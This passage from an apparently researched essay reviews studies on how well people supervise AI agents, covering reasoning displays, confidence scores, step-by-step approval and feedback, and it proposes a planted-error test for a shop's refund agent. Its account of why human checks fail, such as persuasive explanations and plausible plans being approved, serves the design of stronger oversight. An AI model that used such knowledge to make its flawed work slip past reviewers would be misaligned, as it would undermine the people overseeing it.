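| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Reasoning text raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it helped readers, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both, though by only four points for wrong answers.

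People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, and the idea is worth trying. But the evidence is weak. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also shows that asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor test of it, because convincing explanations got good ratings and made people less careful. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

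Showing people how confident an AI is has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displayed confidence levels improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while written explanations made no significant difference. But Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't pick out the wrong answers among those with the same score. If ten refunds each have a score of 90%, for example, a supervisor can expect one error but can't tell from the scores which refund is wrong.

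### When a human check makes results worse

A supervisor's check can lower accuracy as well as raise it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review.

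| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In the first review, the pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

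One set of experiments in the review shows both outcomes with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

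Most of these experiments involved advice on a single decision, not a long run by an agent, so the averages don't predict what will happen in the shop. The pattern does suggest that a human check is likely to help when the supervisor has information the agent didn't, such as the current policy, rather than only the agent's own account. She is then more like the people sorting birds.

Explanations made no significant difference in the first review, but in the second, people gained more from AI that provided them. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The result also comes from comparing people using AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people reject wrong answers.

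### Involving people in the agent's work

Studies have found that people who operate automated machinery monitor it less when it is reliable, and that the further they are from the work, the harder they find it to step in when something fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to the 1980s. An obvious remedy is to show the operator each step and ask for approval.

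*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested that remedy with 248 people, many more than any of the studies of trace displays. An agent planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest only watched. Everyone then answered whether they trusted the plan and the outcome. The study scored each answer as

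calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusted a sound result or distrusted a flawed one, and 0 otherwise

This measure is equivalent to overall accuracy and has the same weakness. The average score for plans was 0.50 because people trusted nearly every plan, whether it was sound or flawed. The groups scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the three tasks where the agent's plan was sound, and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three where it was flawed.

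Taking part didn't make people better at telling good results from bad ones. Scores for trust in the outcome were between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups. Editing lowered the quality of the sound plans on average, because some people changed things that were already right. Approving each action did improve the work on one task, a trip to Japan, where the share of correct results rose from about 5% to 23% because people who noticed that the itinerary was unsuitable could replace it.

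The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model that made mistakes current ones would avoid. People's tendency to approve plausible plans probably hasn't changed much, though, and newer agents write more plausible plans.

### Learning from feedback

Nearly all of these studies lasted about an hour, and people may get better with practice. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected to learn by trial and error what the agent could do, and to concentrate their checks on its weak points. This expectation is reasonable, and some evidence supports it, provided that people find out when the agent was wrong.

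In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five quiz questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some people and always wrong for others. Over the four experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so experience with the chatbot alone had not helped them judge whether to trust it.

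The first experiment, with 123 students, also shows a limit of feedback. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student and was wrong about half the time. When it was wrong after being right four times in a row, students accepted its answer 96% of the time. They had learned how reliable it had been and had no way to notice that this had changed. Similarly, the shop's agent had a good record on $80 refunds in spring but had the wrong rule by autumn.

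Students whose chatbot had always been wrong knew that it often made mistakes, rating how often at 5.6 out of 7. They still adopted its answer to the last question 61% of the time when they had felt unsure about that question. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways in which feedback can fail. It may not change what people believe about the AI, may change their belief too little, or may change their belief without changing what they do. These students are an example of the third, which a survey of their opinions would not have revealed.

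Dissanayake and colleagues studied feedback to people using a programming agent. Their 36 participants each completed six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed.

| Silent defects | First round | Second round |
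|---|---|---|
| Participant ran some extra check | 92% | 91% |
| The check could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Participant fixed it | 28% | 51% |
| Average confidence in the solution (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.09 |

The share of defects that people fixed nearly doubled, although they checked no more often than before. They got better at choosing what to check and at understanding the result. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

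Participants' confidence hardly changed, and they had rated their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. A better warning sign was feeling that they had checked less thoroughly than usual. The 16 participants who fixed only one of their two silent defects rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on it, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the task where they missed the defect.

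These results suggest that feedback helps, but they don't prove that it caused the improvement. Everyone received it, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the program. After seeing the results, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions", which might have made anyone more careful for a while. The effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

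The longer studies measured opinions. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust more often rose after their first use of a programming assistant and fell after extended use. Trust may have fallen because students learned the assistant's real limits, or because a few memorable failures put them off. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers for six months. Of those who answered both times, 77% gave the same productivity rating at the end, while the share reporting that some part of their experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%. Neither result shows whether people accepted the right code more often. The argument that weeks of agent use improve calibration therefore relies on experiments that lasted a few hours at most.

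Ordinary use also provides little of the feedback that worked in those experiments. The customer with the cracked kettle was happy, so the supervisor never learned that the refund was wrong. Each unnoticed bad refund looks like a success and gives her a reason to check less. A shop that wants its supervisors to learn has to tell them whether their judgements were right, and this is easiest with planted errors because the shop already knows what they are.

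### A test that a team can run

Planting errors is an established method. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors the team had planted in an agent-written paper. Half had the paper and its code, and the other half could also question an audit agent about the work. The shop can do something similar with refunds.

1. Collect finished refunds and have two people check each one against the policy and the payment system. Plant errors of kinds that have really occurred, such as an outdated rule, a missing approval or an amount that doesn't match the payment. Put each error in the underlying record, so that every display shows it as it would in daily use.
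2. Keep most of the refunds correct. If half are wrong, as in the Magentic-UI and exam-problem experiments, people soon expect errors and look harder than they would at work. Don't tell them the share.
3. Compare the new screen with whatever supervisors use now. Show each refund on the old display to half of the people and on the new one to the other half, because some errors are much harder than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Also work out the score for accepting everything.
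4. Set the time limit that supervisors have in practice, which for this shop is five minutes per refund, and record how long each decision takes.
5. For each refund, ask whether to accept it, why, and how likely the decision is to be right, from 50% to 100%. The reason matters because someone who rejects the kettle refund over a blurry photograph hasn't found the error.
6. Report correct refunds accepted, wrong refunds rejected, confidence when right and when wrong, and time. Give overall accuracy last.
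7. Repeat the test with new refunds after six weeks of normal use.

The size of the test depends mostly on the number of wrong refunds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements. For a rise in errors caught from 40% to 70%, n is about 40 wrong refunds per display. For a rise in overall accuracy from 84% to 86%, it is about 5,000 refunds per display, which is why a small study that reports only accuracy will nearly always find nothing. The Magentic-UI comparison had 24 wrong answers per display, enough to detect only a very large improvement.

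| Share of refunds that are wrong | Refunds needed per display | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 5 | 200 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 800 | 67 hours |

One in five is a workable compromise for a team of six, who would each spend just under six hours on the two displays. The real number should be somewhat higher, because the formula treats every judgement as independent, and one careless reviewer can miss the same kind of error repeatedly. With only one or two supervisors, the shop can collect the data slowly by adding one planted refund a week to the normal review, which gives 52 in a year at close to the natural rate. It should alternate the two displays each week so that improvement from a year's practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the new screen.

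The six-week repeat can also test whether feedback improves reviewers' judgements. A larger team should tell half of its reviewers each week which planted errors they caught and missed, and tell the other half only when the test is over. If both halves improve equally, practice explains the gain. The second round should also include a rule that changed after the first round, so that some refunds the agent used to handle correctly are now wrong. Reviewers who have only learned that the agent is usually right will accept these refunds, but checking the current rule would reveal the error.

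The team should decide before the test what result would justify the new screen. The shop might require that supervisors catch at least 20 percentage points more of the errors, that needless rejections rise by no more than five points, and that supervisors are no more confident when they miss an error. If the screen fails only the third condition, the shop should look for what is reassuring people, such as a tick or a confidently worded summary, remove it and test again.
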